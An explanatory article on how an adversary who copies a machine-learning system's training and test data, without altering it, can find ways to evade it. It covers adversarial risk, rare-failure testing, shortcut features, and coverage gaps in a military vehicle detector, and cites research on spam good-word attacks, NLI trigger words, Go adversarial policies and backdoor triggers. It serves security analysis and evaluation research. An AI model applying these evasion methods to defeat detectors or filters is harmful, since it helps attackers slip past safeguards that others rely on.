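# Attacks learned from exposed training and test data, without tampering

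## What does it mean for data to be exposed but not tampered with?

A vehicle detector is a computer program that finds cars, trucks or tanks in aerial photographs. To build one with machine learning, developers collect thousands of photographs, pay people to label the vehicles in each, and run an algorithm that adjusts a mathematical model until its labels agree with the human ones. They hold some photographs back to test the result. Suppose someone breaks into the server that stores the training and test data, copies everything and leaves. The intruder doesn't change any images or labels and never accesses the model. The detector then passes its tests, and an air force puts it into service.

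Data is exposed but not tampered with when an adversary can read a system's training or test data but has not changed any of it. A vehicle detector whose data is exposed in this way, for example, is still the one its developers meant to build, but a copy of the data may help someone drive a truck past it undetected.

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science and engineering, described this danger in a report on testing AI for the Air Force. In the chapter on attacks, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), the committee first warned about tampering with the training and test data. It then added that exposing the data, even without manipulation, can give an adversary "an important tool to discover operational manipulation techniques". These techniques interfere with what the system sees once it is in use, for instance by camouflage.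 According to the committee, they can make a system fail in deployment even if it worked properly in both rounds of Air Force testing.

The committee claims only that exposure can help an adversary. It makes this claim in one sentence of a long chapter and cites no experiment or incident to support it. It does not say how often exposure helps, or whether a similar set of photographs would have helped just as much. In the same chapter, the committee advises developers to isolate models, test data and testing tools, and doubts that attacks needing free access to the model are practical against fielded Air Force systems.

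This case is easy to overlook because the committee defined "AI corruption" as manipulation of a system's data, hardware or software that leads to bad results, denies people the use of the system, or forces it to give up hidden information. Copying files from a server doesn't manipulate the data, hardware or software, so there is no corruption to find at the time of the theft. The developers have lost confidentiality. They lose integrity later, when the adversary uses what the copy revealed to make the detector's output wrong, though the data stays sound throughout.

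### The data and the tests

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, give the standard account of how such a model comes about. The training data is a list of pairs $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$, where each $x$ is an input (here a photograph) and each $y$ is the label that people gave it. The model is a function $h_\theta$ whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers $\theta$, its parameters. The learning algorithm looks for the $\theta$ that makes the average error on the training data as small as possible:

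$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from its label. The data and the algorithm determine the trained model, apart from some randomness in the training run, and the intruder has the data.

Developers usually train several versions and compare them on validation data, a portion they have held back from training, and they keep the version that does best there. Test data comes last. It serves only to measure the chosen model, and it must share no items with the training data, since otherwise a model could score well by memorising. For a classifier the score is typically accuracy, the share of test items on which the prediction matches the label. (One trap for readers of the literature: Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards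 and Technology, use "testing data" for the inputs that reach a model in deployment. The Academies committee was worried about the held-back set.)

Checking a model against held-back data is part of what the Air Force calls developmental testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that developmental testers verify that a system meets its technical specifications and contract terms. Independent operational testers then measure whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system, under conditions as close as possible to combat. For the vehicle detector, a developmental test might measure what share of the trucks in the held-back photographs it finds, and an operational test might send a crew to search an exercise ground with it. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers, and one that passes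 moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it returns to developmental testing. Otherwise, it goes into the field.

The committee thought this sequence was a poor fit for AI, although it had served aircraft for about 70 years. The US Department of Defense (2025) has since conceded, in a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include that models react to small changes in input and that their output depends on the training data in complex ways, both of which an adversary can exploit.

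### Evasion attacks

The failure that the intruder hopes to cause is an evasion attack: an input that someone has altered or chosen, at the time of use, so that a trained model gets it wrong. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, wrote the altering kind as a search problem. Given a model $\mathbf{F}$ and an ordinary input $\mathbf{X}$, find the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the model give the wrong answer $\mathbf{Y}^*$ that the adversary wants:

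$$\arg\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{F}(\mathbf{X}+\delta) = \mathbf{Y}^*$$

One attack on a small network that reads handwritten digits succeeded 97% of the time in making the network misread a digit as another digit of the attacker's choice. It changed about 4% of the input on average, and people still read the digits correctly.

Solving that problem directly requires $\mathbf{F}$. The attacker in this experiment knew the network's structure and all its parameters, and did not need the training data. The intruder in the vehicle case has all of the data but not $\mathbf{F}$.

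A second difficulty is that the digit attack edited numbers in a file, whereas a truck driver cannot edit the pixels in somebody else's camera. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy written with self-driving cars in mind, separates attackers who can feed digital input straight to the model from those who must place physical objects where the camera will see them. It also separates a change that works on one particular image from a change that works across a kind of situation, such as snowy or rainy days under most angles and lighting. Disguising a truck from an aircraft requires a physical change that works across situations, which is the harder combination. But a driver who knows which conditions the photographs hardly cover may wait for them without changing anything, and choosing conditions this way also counts as an attack.

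### Where "has the data, not the model" belongs

Researchers use a threat model to specify what an attacker knows, can do and wants. They usually rate the attacker's knowledge on a scale from everything to nothing.

| Level | What the adversary has | In the vehicle case |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge ("white box") | The model's structure and parameters, and the training data | A member of the development team |
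| Partial knowledge ("gray box") | Some of these | A contractor who knows the structure but not the parameters |
| Queries only ("black box") | The power to submit inputs and see the answers | A customer of the same detector, sold as an online service |
| No access | Neither the model nor its answers | Someone who knows only that the detector is flying overhead |

This scale doesn't fit the intruder with the photographs well, because it mostly measures knowledge of the *model*. The intruder belongs in the bottom row by that measure, but knows as much about the data as the development team does.

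Papers use conflicting labels for an intruder who has the exact training data and nothing else. Papernot and colleagues in 2016 called an attack "white box" if the adversary has some information about the model *or* its original training data, which would include this intruder. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white box" for full knowledge and use "gray box" for everything between full and minimal knowledge. The intruder would then be gray box, although none of their gray-box examples describes someone with only the exact training data. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of such attacks, lists evasion "using training data" under "black box". *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) notes that in much of the black-box literature the adversary may know the model's architecture. Readers can therefore infer very little from a paper's colour label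 about whether its attacker held the data.

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, gives a more exact notation. It writes the adversary's knowledge as a list $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$: the training data, the features by which the system represents an input, the learning algorithm, and the learned parameters. A hat marks anything the adversary must replace with a substitute. The limited-knowledge case that researchers usually studied was $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})$, in which the adversary knows the algorithm but has to find similar data. For a spam filter, as *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) suggests, that could mean collecting spam and legitimate mail from another source. The intruder's position is $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$, with the real data but substitutes for the algorithm and parameters. *Towards Poisoning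 of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) calls this limited knowledge with "surrogate learners" and gives the example of a system trained on public data.

The simplest solution is to use two scales instead of one. Assion and colleagues ask separately what the adversary knows about the model and what the adversary knows about the data. On the data scale, the adversary has either all or a significant part of the training data, or surrogate data, meaning fresh examples from the same kind of environment. The intruder can then be classified as having the training data but no access to the model. In driving, they add, any attacker will have at least surrogate data, since anyone can film traffic. More generally, a leak does damage only to the extent that the real data is more useful to the adversary than what they could have gathered without it.

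In their 2015 ranking of adversaries, Papernot and colleagues blurred the distinction between holding the original training data and holding similar data. They ranked a "training data" adversary third of five, below those who know the network and above those who can only query it. They described this adversary as holding a surrogate set from the same distribution as the original data. Someone with the original files would rank at least as high.

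Later experimenters did distinguish these cases. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), on models for tabular data, sets up ten scenarios in which the adversary knows progressively less. In one, the adversary has the full training set but knows neither the architecture nor the training settings. In others, the adversary has only a subset, such as 10%, or a different set from the same distribution. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) counts access to training or testing data as a separate capability, most useful when the model is hidden, because the adversary can train their own classifier on the data to try to replicate the hidden one. This substitute is called a surrogate model, and an attack built on it transfers if it also works on the deployed model. Many transfer attacks still assume that the adversary has high-quality data, such as data from the victim model's own training set, according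 to *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026).

### Poisoning, privacy breaches and contamination

Exposure is easiest to confuse with poisoning, in which an adversary changes training data so that the model learns something the adversary wants. Papernot and colleagues distinguish adversaries who use read access to the training data to mimic the model from those who use write access to corrupt it. Poisoning has to happen before training finishes or before the next retraining, but an adversary who only reads the data can do so years later, as long as a model trained on it is still in use.

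An attack that only reads training data also assumes less about the attacker's access than one that changes it. *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (2024) describes CleanSheet, an attack that requires knowing only a small percentage of the victim's training data, which might come from a public dataset or from a leak after careless storage. The paper argues that checking whether a model learned partly from public data is usually much easier than making sure it learned from data an attacker has planted. That seems right for commercial models built on well-known datasets, but it is less obvious for a military detector, whose training photographs may never have been public.

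A privacy breach harms the people whose details are in the data. If a hospital's training records leak, the patients are worse off even if the hospital never uses the model. A leak of truck photographs may violate nobody's privacy and still endanger the crew that relies on the detector. A single theft can cause both kinds of harm, and the terminology makes them easier to confuse. Vassilev and colleagues note that their field tends to write "privacy" where the rest of computer security would write "confidentiality". Their discussion of privacy covers what people can extract from a deployed model, but data can also be exposed when someone copies the files.

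Benchmark contamination occurs when test items get into a model's training data, or developers tune their system to them, and the score comes out higher than the system deserves. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) recounts how the organisers of two influential image-recognition contests, PASCAL VOC and ImageNet, guarded against this by withholding the labels of the test images and scoring entries on their own server. This protects the score from contestants, but it does less against an adversary who wants to know which scenes the testers used, because the images alone reveal that. In the vehicle case, an outsider has all the test photographs even though there is no contamination. The model never saw them during training, and its score is not inflated.

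### What hashes and signatures can show

Developers who worry about their data often protect it with integrity checks. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file or a collection of files. Changing one pixel of one photograph changes the hash of the collection, so a developer who recorded the hash in January can recompute it in June to learn whether anyone has altered the files. A digital signature ties that hash to the holder of a secret key, so an intruder can't replace both the files and the recorded hash unnoticed. These checks are good defences against poisoning, but they detect only changes made after the developer recorded the hash, so data that was already poisoned in January will pass.

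Hashes and signatures cannot reveal exposure, because reading a file doesn't change it. The hash stays the same and the signature remains valid. Developers can repair tampering by restoring the files from a clean copy and retraining, but exposure has no equivalent repair. Access logs do record reading, but only on machines that keep them, and only if the intruder could not edit them. If the photographs leaked through a contractor's laptop or an old backup drive, the signatures would all verify and the server's log would have no record of the leak.

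## Why can a system pass its tests and still fail against someone who has its data?

Suppose the vehicle detector's photographs leaked years ago and nobody noticed. The detector still passes every test, and its scores are correct. But the scores measure how well it does on photographs of scenes that occur by chance, and an intruder can choose what the camera sees.

### Average error and worst error

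Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, write this difference as formulas. Ordinary risk, which they call expected risk, is the average error on inputs that arrive by chance:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(h_\theta(x),\, y)\big]$$

As before, $h_\theta$ is the trained model, $x$ is a photograph, $y$ is its correct label and $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction is. $D$ is the distribution of inputs, meaning how often each kind of scene turns up, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R$ is the error rate. Developers can't compute $R$ exactly without every photograph the camera might take, so they estimate it from the held-back test data.

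Adversarial risk replaces each input with the worst input near it:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(h_\theta(x'),\, y)\Big]$$

Here $N_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, which are the ones the adversary may turn $x$ into, and $\sup$ means the largest error in that set. If $\epsilon$ is how much repainting a truck driver can get away with, $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of trucks that some permitted paint job would hide. The driver may also leave the truck as it is, so $R_{\text{adv}}$ is never smaller than $R$. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) calls the difference between them *boundary risk*. Developers can learn very little about the size of that difference from a good test score.

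This formula still gives the adversary a random starting point. The truck, the road and the weather are whatever chance provides, and only the paint is up for choice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that real attackers often have much more freedom. Spammers, for example, write their messages from scratch. For an adversary who can pick any input that could occur at all, the relevant quantity is the worst-case risk:

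$$\sup_{(x,y)\in \text{supp}(D)} \ell(h_\theta(x),\, y)$$

The set $\text{supp}(D)$ contains every input that $D$ can produce, however rarely. When $\ell$ takes only the values 0 and 1, the worst-case risk is 1 if the model fails on even one of these inputs. Nearly every real model does, and so gets the worst possible score. Its safety depends on whether an adversary can find a failing input and make it occur.

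### What 10,000 passes can show

Suppose testers give the detector 10,000 independent photographs of trucks and it finds every truck. If its true miss rate is $p$, the chance of this perfect result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

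The testers can say with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most about 3 trucks in 10,000. (The photographs do have to be independent. Ten thousand consecutive frames of one convoy are worth far fewer trials.)

Now suppose that the detector actually misses 1 truck in 100,000, perhaps those parked on one kind of surface with the sun at one angle. The chance that the test contains none of these cases is

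$$(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.905$$

so the test misses the flaw entirely about 90% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing it even once, the testers would need about 300,000 photographs. In ordinary service the flaw would hardly matter. But an adversary who knows about it, and can park only on that surface at that hour, makes the detector fail every time. The bound of 3 in 10,000 is still correct, since it applies to trucks that turn up by chance.

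Tests can miss failures that are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid robot that had learned to stand without falling. A typical version fell about once in 110,000 attempts from random starting poses. Testers would have needed over 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the robot needed for its whole training. Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so rare failures can first appear in deployment even if the test queries are perfectly representative.

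Real detectors also seldom get a perfect score. One that misses 2% of the 10,000 trucks in its test set has 200 known failures. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the adversary alters nothing and hopes that the detector will fail on an ordinary input. An adversary who holds the test data can try items from it until the detector fails on one. An intruder who stole the data can't upload files to somebody else's aircraft, but might be able to restage some of the scenes. If the stolen data also includes the detector's results, the intruder knows which scenes to try.

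Lowering a model's error rate can give only limited protection against an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues report that on one synthetic dataset, a powerful adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose test error was below 1 in 100 million. At the time, nobody had shown that the mathematics behind this result applies to real images.

### Test data with the same flaws as the training data

The calculation so far favors the testers because it assumes that the test photographs resemble those the detector will process in use. Usually they resemble the training photographs instead, because the developer collects one large set, shuffles it and holds some back for testing. The test score then estimates the error rate under the conditions of the collection flights. If the conditions of use differ, a larger test set from the same flights makes that estimate more precise but still doesn't estimate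 the error rate in use.

The National Academies committee gives the example of a model that is inaccurate in the cold because its training data included no below-freezing weather. If all the flights took place in summer, the held-back photographs also show summer, so the test score doesn't measure how well the model works in snow. Snow is then a coverage gap, a condition of use that the data hardly contains. The score also doesn't reveal shortcut features, which are patterns that predict the label in the dataset but aren't what the label means. If nearly all the trucks in the collection stand on dirt tracks, a detector that has partly learned to recognise dirt tracks will do well in training and testing. An intruder who looks through the photographs may notice both problems.

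### How far accuracy falls under attack

Image benchmarks give some idea of how much ordinary and adversarial risk can differ. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 image classifiers trained specifically to resist attack. In the table below, "clean" accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images, and "attacked" accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attack methods. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories, the attack could change each colour value of each pixel by at most 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. On the two CIFAR benchmarks, sets of tiny images in 10 or 100 categories, the limit was 8 steps.

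| Benchmark | Defended models | Average clean | Average attacked | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Even the most robust ImageNet model in this collection loses almost 17 percentage points to changes that people would barely see. The collection's newest models date from 2024, so there may be better ones by now. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested other defended ImageNet models against the same attack on one sample of 1,000 images. They scored about 70–79% on the clean images and 39–54% on the attacked ones.

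A data leak could do less or more damage than these drops suggest. AutoAttack works on the model itself, and someone who has only the data would usually do worse under the same limits. But a truck driver isn't limited to changing colours by at most 4 steps.

Robustness also costs clean accuracy. Bunzel found that the defended ImageNet models scored 8.5 points lower on average than ordinary models of the same architecture. A developer who picks whichever model does best on the held-back photographs will therefore tend to pick one without the defence. Whether that is a bad choice depends on how often adversaries show up. If they are present a fraction $a$ of the time, the expected error is

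$$(1-a)\,R(\theta) + a\,R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$$

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defended model beat an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure assumes one particular attack. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, uses the comparison to argue that tests should approximate real deployment conditions, including the chance that someone is trying to cause errors.

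### Why realistic opponents don't close the gap

Operational testing partly addresses this problem. The exercise ground is closer to the conditions of use than the developer's photographs were, and an opposing team chooses the inputs by hiding trucks under nets and trees. This testing will reveal many flaws that the held-back data could not.

But the opposing team can try only a limited number of attacks in an exercise. $R_{\text{adv}}$ takes the worst input in the permitted set, but an actual opponent finds only the worst one they think of. Their success rate is therefore a lower bound on the true risk, and can be far below it. In their study of weak attacks, Uesato and colleagues attacked published defences again with a stronger search method. A CIFAR-10 defence that had kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation dropped below 10%, and an ImageNet defence went from 75% to zero. The Academies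 committee similarly found that, across the field, defences built to stop known attacks are not effective against novel ones.

Testing a system against stronger opponents helps little if they are only stronger at the ordinary task. The clearest evidence comes from KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and is far stronger than the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet this program loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into bizarre blunders that a normal opponent would have no reason to look for, so tests against the world's top professionals would probably have missed them.

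Fixing the known weakness didn't stop the attacks. The researchers' first adversary beat the Go program KataGo by tricking it into ending the game too early. When they blocked that trick and repeated the training, the new adversary found another weakness, involving large ring-shaped groups of stones. A follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), tested three kinds of defence. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary.

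The Go adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, which is much more access than someone gets by stealing a detector's photographs. But they won by studying one particular system, with little help from general skill at Go, and that lesson still applies to the detector.

Having a system's data makes it easier to study how to defeat it, and the opposing team in a test exercise may not have any. A team that uses standard camouflage and has never seen the training photographs is a weaker adversary than an intruder who has. Test organisers could give the team a copy, but it would have only the weeks before the exercise to study the data, while the intruder may have years.

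### Does exposure matter if the failures exist anyway?

One could object that all of this makes the leak irrelevant, because stealing the photographs doesn't change which trucks the detector misses under the same conditions. Its ordinary, adversarial and worst-case risks all stay the same.

A system's failure rate in testing doesn't measure how hard it is for an adversary to find a failure. If 1 input in 100,000 fails, an adversary who tries inputs at random needs 100,000 attempts on average. When the system detects vehicles from the air, each attempt means driving a truck under a hostile aircraft and working out whether the crew noticed. No one will do that 100,000 times. But if exposed photographs from the system's data let the adversary narrow the search to candidates of which 1 in 50 fails, the average falls to 50 attempts, and the attack becomes practical.

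Uesato and colleagues measured such savings in experiments with a simulated robot. Their training records listed the robot's starting poses and whether earlier, clumsier versions had fallen from them. They trained a second model on these records to predict falls, then tested the finished robot on the poses that the model rated riskiest. The median search found a fall after 33 attempts, compared with 110,000 for random testing. With a simulated racing car, the search took 5 attempts instead of 1,000. Even counting the time spent training the predictor, the robot search was 61 times faster than random testing.

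An intruder with labelled photographs shouldn't expect such a large reduction in attempts. The researchers had records of actual failures and could check every guess on the finished robot. The intruder has neither advantage, and would have to train a surrogate model and hope that its failures are similar to the target's. The experiment is good evidence that development data can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to find rare failures, but it doesn't show how large the reduction would be for someone who has only the inputs and labels. A cruder use of the same records, replaying the exact poses that had caused falls in training, did much worse. It took about 10,000 attempts in the median case and found no failures for one robot.

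Exposure also lets an attacker search where the defender can't see. Someone who probes a detector in the field risks attracting attention, and the operator of an online service can log queries and limit their number. Failed attempts also help the defender. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who can collect samples of an attacker's inputs can train a model on them that does better against that attack. An intruder who works through copied photographs on a private computer gives the defender no samples and sets off no alarms, so the first attempt the air force could observe may be one that works.

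The objection holds for systems that are easy to fool without any data. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across images of handwritten digits and submitted them to what was then the leading defended model. The median number of tries before an error was six, and the method needed no access to the model's parameters, architecture or training data. They also remark that anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Leaked data would add almost nothing to attacks like these. It would help most when failures are too rare to find by blind search but follow a pattern that someone could work out from the data.

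## What can an adversary learn from the data alone, with no model?

An intruder who has the detector's photographs but not the detector can still count what is in them. The counts may reveal shortcut features, such as the dirt tracks under nearly every truck, and coverage gaps, such as the missing snow. The intruder might then add a shortcut feature to the scene, remove one from it, or wait for conditions the photographs don't cover. Finding shortcuts and gaps takes little more than arithmetic, and spammers were already looking for shortcuts more than 20 years ago.

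### Good words in spam

Many spam filters of that time used naive Bayes, a method that scores a message by adding up one number per word. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the score in this form:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_{i} \ln\frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

The term before the sum reflects how much of all mail is spam. Each term in the sum is the log-odds of one word $w_i$, the logarithm of how many times more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail. Words more common in legitimate mail have negative log-odds and lower the score. The filter blocks a message if its score is above a threshold.

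Suppose an intruder copies the training data of such a filter, 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and finds the word "agenda" in 400 of the legitimate ones and 20 of the spam. That is 8% against 0.4%, so the word is 20 times as common in legitimate mail. Its log-odds in favour of legitimate mail are $\ln 20$, or about 3, and adding it to a message lowers the spam score by 3. A message with a score of 7.5 is spam with odds of about 1,800 to 1. With three such words added, the score falls to about −1.5, and the odds are now more than 4 to 1 that the message is legitimate. If the threshold is zero, the message gets through. (The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent. It gives full credit for "agenda", "minutes" and "attendees" even if they nearly always appear together.)

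For data with more than two labels, researchers often use pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead. It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \ln\frac{P(\text{word}, \text{label})}{P(\text{word})\,P(\text{label})}$$

"Agenda" appears in 420 messages, so if it had nothing to do with the label, about 210 of them would be legitimate. The actual number is 400, which gives a PMI with "legitimate" of $\ln(400/210)$, or 0.64. The PMI with "spam" is $\ln(20/210)$, or −2.35. The difference is 3, the same log-odds as before.

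Spammers didn't have the filters' training data, so they had to guess which words would make a message look legitimate. Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested this guessing against two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, using 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections. They took one short spam message that both filters caught and added between 10 and 400 random words to it, making 1,000 versions at each length. One series used dictionary words, and the other used common English words, leaving out any that looked like spam. With 100 common words, SpamBayes accepted 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate. With 100 dictionary words, it accepted none but marked 978 as "unsure". CRM114 caught every message in both series, and the common words raised its spam scores.

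Lowd and Meek made a better guess by choosing words that were common in ordinary English, such as news articles, but rare in a public archive of spam. They used these sources because they assumed that a spammer can't easily get other people's legitimate mail. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but sets all the weights jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail. The table shows how many added words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through.

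| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes the score worse | Makes the score worse |
| Most frequent words in English (best list) | 898 | 845 |
| Common in English but rare in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 |
| By testing words on the filter itself (best attack) | 29, after about 62,000 queries | 9, after about 69,000 queries |

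None of these spammers had the training data. But Lowd and Meek remark that anyone with the exact training data and configuration of the naive Bayes filter could work out its exact weights. That person could compile the 29-word list, or a better one, without sending the filter any messages. The maximum entropy filter is harder to attack this way, because counting words doesn't give its weights. The list drawn from news articles needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 735 against maximum entropy.

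Some defences rely on the spammer having to guess which words a user's mail contains. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal to protect filters from poisoning by trusting a word only if an attacker is unlikely to know whether it belongs to the user's vocabulary. An attacker who has stolen the user's mail knows that vocabulary and doesn't have to guess.

### Clues that annotators leave

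Spam filters look for certain words because those words really are more common in spam. In other datasets, words predict the label only because of how people made the data. One example is SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. Crowd workers saw a photo caption as the premise and had to write one hypothesis that was definitely true (labeled "entailment"), one that might be true ("neutral") and one that was definitely false ("contradiction").

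Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label, even though nobody should be able to tell whether a hypothesis contradicts a premise without seeing the premise. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, the classifier scored 52–54%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

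"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" ranked words by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label, after adding 100 to every count to keep rare words from ranking high by chance. Contradictions often used "nobody", "no" and "sleeping", which contradicts any activity. They also often used "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Entailed sentences often used general words like "animal" and "outdoors". Both words appear in a sample answer in the crowd workers' instructions, so an adversary who found the instructions with the data could have guessed some of the shortcuts without counting any words.

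The same classifier can sort test items by how likely they are to fool other models. Gururangan and colleagues called an SNLI item "easy" if their classifier labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" otherwise. Three of the strongest full models of the time, which did see the premises, got 7–8% of the easy items wrong and 27–31% of the hard ones. Someone with only the data could have picked out items about four times as likely as the rest to fool these models. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) points out that the overall test score hides the problem because the test items contain the same clues as the training items.

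Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) turned the clues into attacks in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. With full access to two SNLI models, they searched for single words that would change the models' answers when placed in front of any hypothesis. Adding "nobody" reduced accuracy on entailment items from about 90% to 0.5% or less, both on these models and on a third that they had not used in the search. They then ranked the words in the dataset by PMI, and "nobody" ranked highest for contradiction.

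Wallace and colleagues also took high-PMI words straight from the data, without searching a model. For this dataset, counting words worked nearly as well as having the models. One model's accuracy on entailment items fell from 89% to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". "Tv" lowered accuracy the most even though it doesn't negate anything, whereas "no" can change a sentence's meaning, which might justify a different answer.

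Even a rare word that predicts a label can be useful to an attacker. "Nobody" appears in only about 0.1% of the contradictions in SNLI. It is too rare to explain much of the models' test scores, but an attacker can put it in every sentence.

The attack was much less effective on contradiction items, where the best trigger words lowered accuracy by only about 8 to 19 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger word can't create that overlap, since the attacker chooses it without seeing the sentences.

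### Objects in photographs

If the labels of a photograph list everything in it, an intruder can count objects in the same way as words. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) did this for ImageNet and Open Images, two large public collections. They built a network in which each object is a point, and the line between two objects records how many pictures contain both. They looked for objects with many strong connections, such as jeans, chairs and wheels, as candidate triggers. A trigger is an object whose presence makes a model give a label the attacker chose.

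Counting helped the attacker choose the trigger object, but this attack is a form of poisoning and requires control over training. The researchers took pictures containing the trigger, such as jeans with a guitar or a motorcycle, and gave them all the same false label. These pictures made up 20% of the training data. The trigger produced the false label 68% of the time in the resulting models, compared with 0% in models trained without the relabelled pictures.

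The method also tends to select objects that are unlikely to be shortcuts. Jeans were a good trigger because they appear with many different things, which makes them a poor clue to what else is in the picture. An intruder who wants a shortcut that the model has already learned should look instead for objects that appear mostly with one label. Wenger and colleagues suggest that others could also use their network analysis to find such correlations.

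Image models trained on honest labels can learn shortcuts strong enough to attack. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found features in ImageNet that were enough to make a classifier name a class when the object itself was absent. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 weaknesses that attackers could exploit in the same way as planted backdoors. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them. However, both groups used trained models to find these shortcuts, and the intruder doesn't have one.

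### Conditions missing from the data

An intruder can find coverage gaps mostly by listing the conditions that matter when the system is in use and counting how many examples show each one. Digital photographs often record the time, place and camera settings, and a person can see the weather and viewing angle. For a text filter, the conditions might be languages, and for a malware detector, they might be file types.

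Combinations of conditions can be rare even when each condition on its own looks well covered. Suppose the vehicle detector has 40,000 training photographs, of which 5% show rain, 5% show dusk and 4% show a truck from a low angle. A summary of the data would report 2,000 photographs in rain, 2,000 at dusk and 1,600 from a low angle. But if the conditions are independent, the expected number with all three is

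$$40{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.04 = 4$$

A test set of 10,000 photographs with the same mix would contain about one such photograph. A driver who knew this could choose to move at dusk in the rain, though the aircraft's crew would still decide the angle.

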